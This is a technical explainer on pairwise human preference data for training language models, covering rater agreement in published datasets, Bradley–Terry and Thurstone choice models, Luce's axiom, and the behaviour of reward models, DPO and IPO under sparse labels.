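# Pairwise human preference data: how the pairs are sampled and what they assume about the rater

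## How a preference pair is made and what it records

A preference pair is a prompt and two outputs, usually written by a language model, with one output marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. A human rater makes this choice after reading the outputs side by side. Developers of chat assistants collect tens of thousands of these choices and train their models on them, using a family of methods known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* repeats the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it much easier to judge an answer than to write one.

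To train a model on stored choices, developers have to make an assumption about how the rater chose. They usually assume that some true probability governs each choice, and often that this probability comes from a hidden score attached to each output. Researchers disagree about what that probability is and whether the score exists. Much of this disagreement arises because the record contains less information than one might expect.

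### From prompt to stored label

For each prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. It can therefore be treated as a policy π, where π(y | x) is the probability that it produces output y. Sampling it twice on the same prompt usually gives two different texts.

To make a preference pair, a developer draws a prompt x, perhaps from customer queries or website posts, or lets the rater type one. The developer draws two outputs, y and y', shows them to the rater, and asks a question such as "Which is more helpful?" The stored record is a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the output the rater chose and y_l is the other.

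The two outputs can both be samples from one model, or a sample from the current policy can be paired with a sample from an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved earlier in training) or with text that a person wrote. On public leaderboards, where users vote between anonymous systems, each output comes from a different model. The distribution that produces the outputs raters see is called the behaviour policy, written μ. When one source is the standard of comparison for the other, it is called the baseline. Often μ is a mixture of whatever models a team had running at the time, and the mixture affects what a model later learns from the pairs.

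### Collection designs and how often raters agree

The procedure is older than chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between video clips of the agent's own behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The rater could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The team recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs marked "can't tell". To choose the pairs, the team trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed raters the ones on which the predictors disagreed most. This heuristic made results worse on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues report no rate of agreement between raters. On many Atari games, they found human labels about as effective as 40% fewer error-free simulated labels, and they list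 human error and inconsistency between raters among the possible reasons for the difference.

People found it harder to agree on text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers drew the competing outputs from a single policy. The researchers agreed with their hired raters 46% of the time on summaries, where random guessing would have given 25%. They noted that when outputs are similar, there is no unambiguous right answer, so even raters who understand the task the same way will disagree.

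Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their raters more carefully. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. Of about 65,000 comparisons, roughly 28,000 paired a model's summary with one by the post's own author, roughly 27,000 paired two samples from the same policy, and the rest paired samples from different policies. The team sampled from whichever policies seemed best at the time rather than planning this mixture. Raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and most pairs got one label. When several raters saw the same pair, two of them agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters comparing two samples from one trained policy to about 85% for the most proficient comparing a model's summary with the human one.

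For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected rankings instead of single comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Most outputs came from models fine-tuned on human-written examples, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. A ranking of K outputs splits into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, its model overfitted within a single pass. A ranking also cannot contain a cycle, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the pairs look consistent even if the rater would have been inconsistent when judging them one at a time. The raters who produced the training data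 agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and raters in a separate group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected preferences during conversations. At each turn, the rater saw two outputs, from the same model or from two different ones, and picked the one with which to continue. In some conversations, raters were asked to pick the more helpful and honest output. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful output. The outputs came first from a lightly tuned model, then from the best of (usually) sixteen samples as chosen by an early reward model, and then from models trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and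 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. Researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The team had picked raters for the quality of their writing in the conversations, without filtering on agreement, and the figure compares researchers with raters, so it is not exactly comparable with the 72.6% at OpenAI.

More recent datasets tend to collect several judgements per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs, each with outputs from two different models out of a pool of 17. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 to +3 and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team then kept only the three judgements per pair that agreed most with each other, and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart. After this filtering, the weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects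 for chance, was 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The filtering accounts for some of this high agreement, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle private information, has a raw agreement rate of 78.1% on preferences, close to the rates of 2020 and 2022.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 ChatGPT users judged pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to notes about the user and one without. An automatic filter had already selected the questions on which the two answers differed most. Unusually, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

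### The preference probability

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a compact notation for all this. For a prompt x, two outputs y and y' come independently from μ(· | x). The preference probability p*(y ≻ y' | x) is the true chance that y wins. They define it as an average over people,

p*(y ≻ y' | x) = E_h[ 1{h prefers y to y' given x} ],

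where h is a human drawn at random and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 if it does not. Nobody observes p* directly. The dataset holds a single draw from a Bernoulli distribution with that mean, in other words one flip of a coin that lands on "y wins" with probability p*.

Averaging over the opponent gives the chance that y beats a typical output of μ:

p*(y ≻ μ | x) = E_{y'∼μ(·|x)}[ p*(y ≻ y' | x) ].

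Averaging once more, over prompts x from a distribution ρ and over the outputs of a policy π, gives the win rate of π over μ:

p*(π ≻ μ) = E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x)}[ p*(y ≻ μ | x) ].

Suppose there is one prompt, π always writes A, and μ writes B half the time and C the other half. If raters choose A over B with probability 0.9 and A over C with probability 0.4, π's win rate over μ is 0.65, even though raters usually prefer C to A.

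In these formulas μ is both the behaviour policy and the baseline. Practitioners often separate the two. Ouyang and colleagues measured most of their models against a fixed baseline, a supervised model with mid-range performance. Their largest model won 85% of the time when the baseline was the original GPT-3 instead. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries as the baseline, and their smaller trained model won 61% of the time.

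If the first output in every pair comes from π and the second from μ, one label per pair is enough to estimate π's win rate over μ, because the noise in individual labels averages out over many pairs. But one label is far too little to estimate p* for a particular pair. Azar and colleagues take the case of p* = 0.8, where a single label gives an estimate of either 100% or 0%. Three independent labels will all favour y about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which again gives an estimate of 100%. Estimating p* to within ten percentage points takes around sixty labels, and none of the datasets above has close to that many per pair.

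An agreement rate averages over pairs, so it doesn't show how likely raters are to prefer one output on any particular pair. Stiennon and colleagues report a rate of about 72%. Two independent raters would agree that often if each had a 0.83 probability of choosing the favoured output on every pair (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). They would also agree that often if raters were unanimous on 44% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 56%.

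### Where the randomness could come from

Even an exact value of p* would leave open what the probability is about. Take p* = 0.8 again.

Raters may waver. The same person, shown the same pair on another day, might choose differently, and 0.8 would be how often they choose y. Christiano and colleagues included a crude version of this in their training by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the choice. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are more direct evidence. If each judgement were an independent draw with the same probability on every pair, a 68% repeat rate would correspond to a preference probability of exactly 0.8. This estimate is rough, because it uses only 75 comparisons and counts a move from a clear choice to "about the same" as a failure to repeat. Still, the repeat rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person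 has a fixed answer.

Alternatively, every rater may have a firm answer, with 80% preferring y and 20% preferring y'. Read literally, the definition from Azar and colleagues describes this case, because the indicator inside the average gives each person a fixed answer. Replacing it with a personal probability p_h(y ≻ y' | x) would allow for both individual uncertainty and disagreement between raters. Stiennon and colleagues give an example where firm disagreement is plausible. A Reddit user had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of the post but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed, while the other was accurate but missed the point. Four raters chose the first and three the second. Raters who care most about coverage could choose the first every time, while those who care most about accuracy could always choose the second.

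The rater's choice may instead be fully determined by facts that nobody recorded, such as who the rater was, what they had just read, or whether they spotted an error. The probability then describes the analyst's ignorance, and it moves towards 0 or 1 as the analyst learns more. Bai and colleagues tested whether their model's predictions were calibrated, meaning that among pairs with a predicted probability of 80%, the predicted winner wins 80% of the time. A model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmfulness data was slightly underconfident. But a calibrated 80% is consistent with wavering raters, a divided population, or raters whose choices a better-informed analyst could predict perfectly.

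Some disagreement between raters may come from missing information. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time in one sample, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Perhaps one had pointed out something the other had overlooked, though discussion can also lead people to agree for other reasons.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to use one set of pairs to measure both how often raters agree with themselves when they judge a pair again and how often different raters agree with each other. The figures of 68% for self-agreement and 72% to 78% for agreement between raters come from tasks, raters and pairs that are too different to show that wavering accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

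### What the record drops

Raters often record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Bai and colleagues collected these grades, then discarded every comparison at the weakest setting and treated the rest as equal. Lambert says that almost everyone reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" in practice. The grades were informative, at least in the repeat judgements three days apart, where people stuck to 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better". Discarding weak preferences is still not obviously right, because in the summarisation data reward models did better with low-confidence labels than without them, although these labels helped less than confident ones.

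Some collectors delete ties after raters have compared the pairs, and others don't let raters choose a tie. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) deletes them, leaving 6,858 comparisons of websites built by pairs of anonymous models. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instructs each rater to pick one of two reports and uses a majority vote among at least three raters to handle ambiguous cases. Under these instructions, a rater who sees no difference must still pick a report, and the record doesn't distinguish that choice from a real preference.

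*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) illustrates how much disagreement deleting ties can hide. Six people judged 120 pairs with a tie option, and the researchers excluded one person for agreeing less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. With ties counted, agreement was 0.47 on a similar chance-corrected measure.

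The rater's identity is usually lost too, or it is recorded but useless because no two raters saw the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that estimating disagreement takes at least two independent judgements of the same outputs, and that many open datasets have plenty of raters but give each a separate set. A single label per pair is so standard that researchers recreate it on purpose. The MultiPref dataset has four judgements per pair from a pool of 227 raters, but the training runs in *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate ordinary RLHF data. Losing this information matters because p* is an average over some population of humans, and that population can be very small. At one stage of the Anthropic project, roughly twenty people had produced about 80% of the data. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced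 in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), preserves some of this information. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, enough to begin to see individual patterns.

The preference pair also omits the rater's reasons. The raters who compared research reports wrote one to three sentences explaining each choice, but the collectors used these explanations for auditing, not training. A vote for y because it was accurate therefore produces the same triple as a vote for y because it was longer.

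### How the pairs become a training signal

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number r(x, y), the score, also called the reward. Developers train it on preference pairs by minimising the average of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This pushes the winner's score above the loser's. It also builds in the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the preference probability is this function of the difference between two scores. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

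The developer then trains the policy to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x)}[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The reference policy need not be the behaviour policy μ that generated the pairs.

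Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known formula, and one can turn it around to express the score through the policy itself, as τ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss makes the constant cancel and leaves a loss on the policy alone:

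−log σ( τ log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − τ log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly, the optimal policy is the same by either route, as Azar and colleagues explain.

Reward modeling and DPO can both learn from one label per pair because each fits a single network to all the choices at once. The network scores responses, explicitly in a reward model and implicitly in DPO. Because its parameters are shared across pairs, a label on one pair also changes the estimated probabilities for many pairs that no rater saw. The reliability of those estimates depends on whether raters' choices actually follow a score.

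## The view that every output has a score and raters report it with noise

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone argued for a hidden score to explain how people compare handwriting samples, drawings and lifted weights. An observer who judges the same two samples again often gives a different answer. Thurstone concluded that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, scattered around a most common value, which is its score. The observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Mistakes are rare when two scores are far apart and common when they are close.

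Applied to language models, the view is that an output has a fixed quality r(x, y) for its prompt, that raters perceive it with random error, and that most disagreement between raters comes from this error. The repeat judgements described earlier fit this view, since strong preferences were more stable than slight ones. Scores also leave a developer fewer numbers to estimate. Ten outputs for one prompt form 45 pairs. If each pair has its own preference probability, the developer has to estimate 45 numbers, but if the outputs have scores, nine score differences determine all 45 probabilities.

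### From random error to the logistic curve

Write the rater's impression of y as r(x, y) + e, where e is a random error, and the impression of y' as r(x, y') + e'. The rater chooses y when its impression is the higher one, so

p*(y ≻ y' | x) = P( e' − e < r(x, y) − r(x, y') ).

The distribution of the errors determines the curve that turns a score difference into a probability. Thurstone used normally distributed errors. The Bradley–Terry model comes from errors with a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential or extreme-value distribution, for which P(e ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t)). Its density looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail.

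Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof. A Gumbel error has the same distribution as −log E, where E is the waiting time for a bell that rings at random, once per minute on average. Let v = exp(r(x, y)) and v' = exp(r(x, y')). The impression of y is then log(v/E), and the rater chooses y when E/v is smaller than E'/v'. But E/v is the waiting time for a bell that rings v times per minute on average, and the chance that this bell rings before one with rate v' is v/(v + v'). Therefore

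p*(y ≻ y' | x) = v/(v + v') = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The error can come from variation in one rater's judgments or from differences between raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by giving each rater a fixed bias about each output. Each rater's choice is then certain, and the probability comes entirely from drawing a rater at random. So the view can allow for raters who firmly disagree as well as raters who waver, as long as the biases are distributed in the right way around a common score. Thurstone worried about this condition. His law was mainly about one observer judging each pair many times, and he thought it safe to extend to a group "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a sample.

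The choice of the Gumbel distribution over the normal one matters much less. Yellott notes that the two give nearly identical predictions for pairs, and proves that some other error distributions lead to exactly the same logistic curve. A good fit to pairs therefore can't show that the errors are Gumbel. For the same reason, a wrong guess about the errors may do little harm. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports simulations that assumed the Bradley–Terry model when the choices had other kinds of noise, and the results on small two-dimensional problems were fairly robust.

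### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula without mentioning impressions or errors. Under his choice axiom, when people pick one option from a set, the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is in the set. If people who see nine answers pick y four times as often as y', people who see only y and y' also pick y four times as often.

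Let v(y) be the probability that a person picks y from the full set of outputs for a prompt, and assume that none of these probabilities is zero. By the axiom, the odds of y over y' in a two-way choice are v(y)/v(y'). The probabilities of choosing y and y' in that choice add up to 1, so the probability of choosing y is v(y)/(v(y) + v(y')). Setting r(x, y) = log v(y) gives the Bradley–Terry formula again.

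Here the score summarises observable choices and need not exist in the rater's head. Thurstone did not insist that his own scale was psychologically real either, and called it "at best an artificial construct". Someone who finds hidden scores implausible as psychology can still accept the axiom as a description of behaviour.

Yellott connected the two derivations. If people choose by comparing impressions with independent errors, and some of their choices are among three options, their choices obey Luce's axiom only if the errors are Gumbel. A weaker principle also requires independent errors to be Gumbel. Under this principle, someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should be just as likely to take coffee if the host puts out five identical cups of each.

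### Fitting scores to preference pairs

If the formula holds and raters choose independently, the probability of the dataset is the product of σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over all its pairs. The scores that make the data most probable minimise the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors, which is the reward-model loss given earlier. For example, if raters chose y over y' in 80 of 100 comparisons, the loss on these comparisons is lowest when r(x, y) − r(x, y') is log 4 ≈ 1.39, where σ equals 0.8.

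Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe this as the predominant approach. They prove that minimising the loss brings the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. If some setting of the scores reproduces the true probabilities, minimising the loss recovers them, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

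Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to both scores in a pair changes nothing. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so this constant may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 for an answer about tax and 3 for a poem therefore doesn't show that the tax answer is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises this as a practical problem, since a developer can't set a trustworthy threshold for an acceptable answer. The constant doesn't affect the penalised training of a policy, because it adds the same amount for a given prompt whatever the policy writes. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their scores to have a mean of zero.

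The formula is harder to apply to reward modelling than to sport and chess, where it was used earlier, because each output in a preference dataset typically appears only once. N outputs therefore come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, about 26,000 for each model. A reward model needs fewer comparisons because it computes the score from features of the text, so similar outputs get similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that if a true score exists and varies smoothly with those features, the network's score differences converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows.

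*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels an error-free rater would have given. The trend found with clean labels persisted, although the fit was slightly looser. This is good evidence that a third of the labels can be wrong without ruining training, if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. The experiment doesn't test whether human errors follow that model, because it used the model to generate the noise.

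### What the formula rules out

The formula strongly constrains how choices on different pairs relate to each other. Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in each case. Under the formula, score differences add, so odds multiply, and the odds of A over C must be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. This means raters choose A over C 16/17 of the time, or about 94.1%.

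Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 70% of the time. No set of scores fits all three rates, but training still produces scores. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C. Each prediction is off by about twelve percentage points, even with unlimited data, though the scores still rank the outputs in the right order.

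An equivalent test uses what Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) call Luce's product rule in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. Under the formula, the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A have the same product as the probabilities of B over A, C over B and A over C. In the example, the two products are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.192 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028. The statistical tests discussed later address whether real raters depart this far from the rule.

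Passing the test would not prove that raters have scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula also holds if someone makes each pair by drawing the preferred output from a "good" source and the dispreferred output independently from a "bad" one. An output's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad one. A developer could build such a dataset without raters, and the Bradley–Terry model would fit it perfectly.

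Multiplying odds also makes some predictions sensitive to small differences in the estimated probabilities. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, imagine two reward models trained on the same data. Both give C a 2% chance of beating B, but one gives A a 98.01% chance of beating C and the other gives it 99.99%. Although the models differ by less than two percentage points on these pairs, the formula gives A about a 50% chance of beating B under the first model and more than 99% under the second (the paper prints 96%, which seems to be a slip). A few labels change the estimated odds most when preferences are nearly unanimous, so this could easily happen.

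Cycles are impossible under the formula. If raters usually choose A over B and B over C, then A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, so raters must usually choose A over C.

The view also assumes Luce's axiom, that adding a third option doesn't change how popular the first two are relative to each other. If people split evenly between a short answer and a detailed one, and a paraphrase of the detailed answer is added, the axiom implies that all three will be equally popular, so the short answer's share falls from a half to a third. But people who like short answers have no reason to switch, so one would expect the two detailed answers to split the other half between them. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences for text violate the axiom, and that standard methods can therefore train models to give responses that people don't prefer, particularly when developers change the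 format of the question. Raters who see only two outputs never face a third option, but the InstructGPT raters ranked several outputs at a time. Splitting such a ranking into independent pairs assumes that the other outputs made no difference.

Finally, the error rate depends only on the score difference. Two long legal answers with a score difference of 1 must have the same error rate as two one-line jokes with a difference of 1. Thurstone's full law allowed an ambiguous sample to have a wider spread of impressions than a clear one, and he treated equal spreads as a simplification for "rather coarse scaling". The Bradley–Terry model always makes this simplification. It also never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which causes problems for DPO when every label on a pair favors the same response.

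### The 10% error term

Christiano and colleagues found one of these consequences hard to accept in 2017. Under the formula, errors vanish as the score difference grows, while real people sometimes press the wrong button. This is why they assumed the 10% chance of a random answer mentioned earlier, which changes the predicted probability to

0.9 · σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ) + 0.05.

With the error term, the predicted probability that a rater prefers a given output stays between 5% and 95%. This matters most for labels that contradict a large score difference. Without the error term, a label that contradicts a difference of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, and training will distort other scores to reduce it. With the term, the same label adds about 3, and the loss barely grows for larger differences, so training can treat the label as a rater's mistake.

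The term is sensible, but it gives up part of the original view by treating some labels as carrying no information about the score. It also breaks the rule that odds multiply, so the new formula no longer follows from Luce's axiom. It assumes that slips are equally common for every rater and every pair, which would be wrong if most slips came from tired raters or difficult prompts. The standard loss, as Pukdee and colleagues write it in 2026, has no such term.

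### Whether the right order is enough

If the curve can be adjusted like this, its exact shape may not matter much, and Sun and colleagues defend reward models on these grounds. They argue that a reward model's job is to identify the better output, so it only has to put outputs in the same order as the true scores. The learned score may therefore be any strictly increasing function of the true one. They replace the Bradley–Terry formula with a looser assumption, that raters pick the better output at least half the time and do so more often as the true score difference grows. They also train ordinary classifiers to predict whether an output will win its comparison, use the classifier's output as the score, and report good results from more than 12,000 training runs.

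The table below shows how much this relaxes the original assumption. In every row, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time.

| Assumption | How often A must beat C |
| --- | --- |
| Gumbel errors (Bradley–Terry) | 94.1% |
| Normal errors with equal spread | 95.4% |
| Exponential errors | 92.0% |
| Bradley–Terry with the 10% error term | 91.5% |
| Normal errors with a different spread for each output | 80% or more |
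| Any curve that rises with the score difference | More than 80% |
| A correct order and nothing else | More than 50% |

The rows with a specific curve differ by only a few percentage points, which supports the claim that the exact formula is unnecessary. But a true rate of 70% would contradict every row except the last, including the assumption that Sun and colleagues use instead of the formula. Under that assumption, if the score difference between A and C is larger than that between A and B, raters should pick A over C at least as reliably as they pick A over B. Only a model that keeps the order of the scores but assumes no link between score differences and error rates allows a rate of 70%.

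The order of the scores is enough for a system that generates several outputs and returns the one with the highest score, which is one of the uses Sun and colleagues have in mind. It is not enough for the usual way of training a policy, because the best policy under the penalised objective gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ), which depends on the sizes of the differences between scores. If three outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and τ = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 keep the same order but give 49%, 44% and 7%.

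Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, works out which features of the scores determine the best policy. With a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant and shifting them by a different amount for each prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Other increasing transformations generally change it, so assuming the wrong curve can lead to the wrong policy. Kallus therefore estimates the curve from the data. This works because score differences add up across triples of outputs, which determines the scores up to that scaling and shifting if the comparisons are varied enough. The method doesn't require a logistic curve, but it still assumes that choices depend on a score difference.

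Sun and colleagues' formal guarantee about order is also weak at realistic noise levels. It gives a lower bound on how often the model ranks a pair correctly, and that bound exceeds 50% only if the model matches more than 98% of the labels. When two raters agree 72% to 78% of the time, even a perfect model can't match more than about 87%. The underlying idea doesn't depend on this bound, though. With enough labels, the noise on each pair averages out, and if an ordering agrees with the majority on every pair, it is the one that matches the most labels.

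Even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the standard loss may not recover it. Suppose that raters choose B over R 60% of the time, R over G 90% of the time and B over G 55% of the time. The majority order is B, R, G, with no cycle. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three pairs gives R the highest score, because R wins more of its comparisons overall. If G is removed from the data, B scores highest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation. With two options, RLHF produced a policy that almost always chose the majority winner, B. When the researchers added a third option, the policy put almost all its probability on R.

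If the majority preferences form a cycle, there is no correct order. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. Any ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset contains few comparisons of C with A, the model will rank A first, then B, then C, and that ranking will reflect which pairs the developer collected as much as what the raters preferred.

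## The view that raters have choice probabilities but no underlying score

When majority preferences form a cycle, no score can rank the outputs consistently with them. One response is to give up on the score and treat the preference probability p*(y ≻ y' | x) as the basic fact about raters. On this view, how often raters choose A over B, and B over C, doesn't determine how often they choose A over C. The only constraint is that p*(y ≻ y' | x) and p*(y' ≻ y | x) add up to 1.

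The view still assumes that raters have a stable probability of choosing y over y', and that each label is a draw from it. A developer can check this probability by asking more raters about the pair, but nobody can observe a score. The view also allows for scores on some prompts, such as arithmetic questions, without requiring them on all.

The drawback of this view is that "the best output" no longer has an obvious meaning, because pairwise probabilities alone don't provide a score by which one output is highest. The developer therefore has to decide what the policy should maximise.

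### A general objective

Azar and colleagues propose a family of objectives, which they call ΨPO. The developer picks a non-decreasing function Ψ that turns a probability into a number, and maximises

E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x), y'∼μ(·|x)}[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y' | x) ) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The policy writes y, the baseline μ writes y', and the policy earns Ψ of the chance that raters choose y. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is the same as before. For a single prompt, the best policy is

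π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( E_{y'∼μ}[ Ψ(p*(y ≻ y')) ] / τ ).

The standard methods correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y over y' are r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' gives r(y) minus the baseline's average score, a constant that the policy can't affect. The objective is then the usual one, expected score minus the penalty, so it has the same best policy as the objectives used in reward-model training and DPO.

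The usual objective looks odd when written in terms of choice probabilities, because raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. A developer who wanted outputs that more raters prefer would probably not weight these two gains equally.

A policy that maximises the average score may not maximise the win rate, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, consider three outputs with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint that the policy must write the first output twice as often as the second. A policy that writes only the first two outputs, in that proportion, has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always writes the third averages 0.69, but raters prefer its output to the other policy's 50.5% of the time. The margin is tiny and the constraint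 is contrived, but a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy can act in much the same way.

### When all the labels on a pair agree

The log-odds function has a more practical problem when p*(y ≻ y') = 1. The log-odds are then infinite, and the best policy gives y' zero probability, however large τ is. Most pairs have only one label, so the labels on a pair are usually unanimous, even though real raters may seldom be.

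Suppose the reference policy writes two outputs, y and y', half the time each, and raters choose y over y' 80% of the time. If the log-odds objective uses this true rate, the best policy writes y 80% of the time when τ = 1 and 53% of the time when τ = 10, so the penalty works as intended. Now suppose the developer has only three labels. There is a 51% chance that all three favour y, in which case the estimated log-odds are infinite and the DPO optimum gives y' a probability of zero for every value of τ. With a single label, one output always gets a probability of zero, and 20% of the time it is the better one.

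Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three outputs and one label per pair, where the labels happened to form a consistent ranking. During 18,000 training steps, DPO converged to always producing the top-ranked output, at every penalty strength they tried. They add that DPO pushes the probability of any output that never wins a comparison towards zero, and they expect such outputs to be common in real data. If each output appears in only one pair, half of all outputs never win.

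A language model trained with DPO won't usually reach these extremes, because its parameters are shared across many pairs and developers stop training early. But then early stopping, rather than the penalty meant for this purpose, limits how far the policy moves.

Reward models have the same infinite optimum, since the loss on a one-sided pair keeps falling as the score difference grows. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite, so the penalty on the policy still constrains it. Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting of the reward model explains why RLHF may be more robust than DPO. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this unintended protection.

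### Identity preference optimisation

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. The objective becomes the policy's win rate over the baseline, minus the penalty:

p*(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( p*(y ≻ μ)/τ ). A win rate is between 0 and 1, so the odds between two outputs differ from their reference odds by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). The table compares the best policies in the two-output example, with a baseline that also produces each output half the time.

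| Probability that the best policy writes y | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, true rate of 80% | 80% | 53% |
| DPO, three labels that all favour y | 100% | 100% |
| IPO, true rate of 80% | 57% | 51% |
| IPO, three labels that all favour y | 62% | 51% |

The two methods use τ on different scales, so the rows are best compared within each method. Three lucky labels move the IPO policy by at most five percentage points, but they move the DPO policy by 20 points under the weak penalty and 47 under the strong one.

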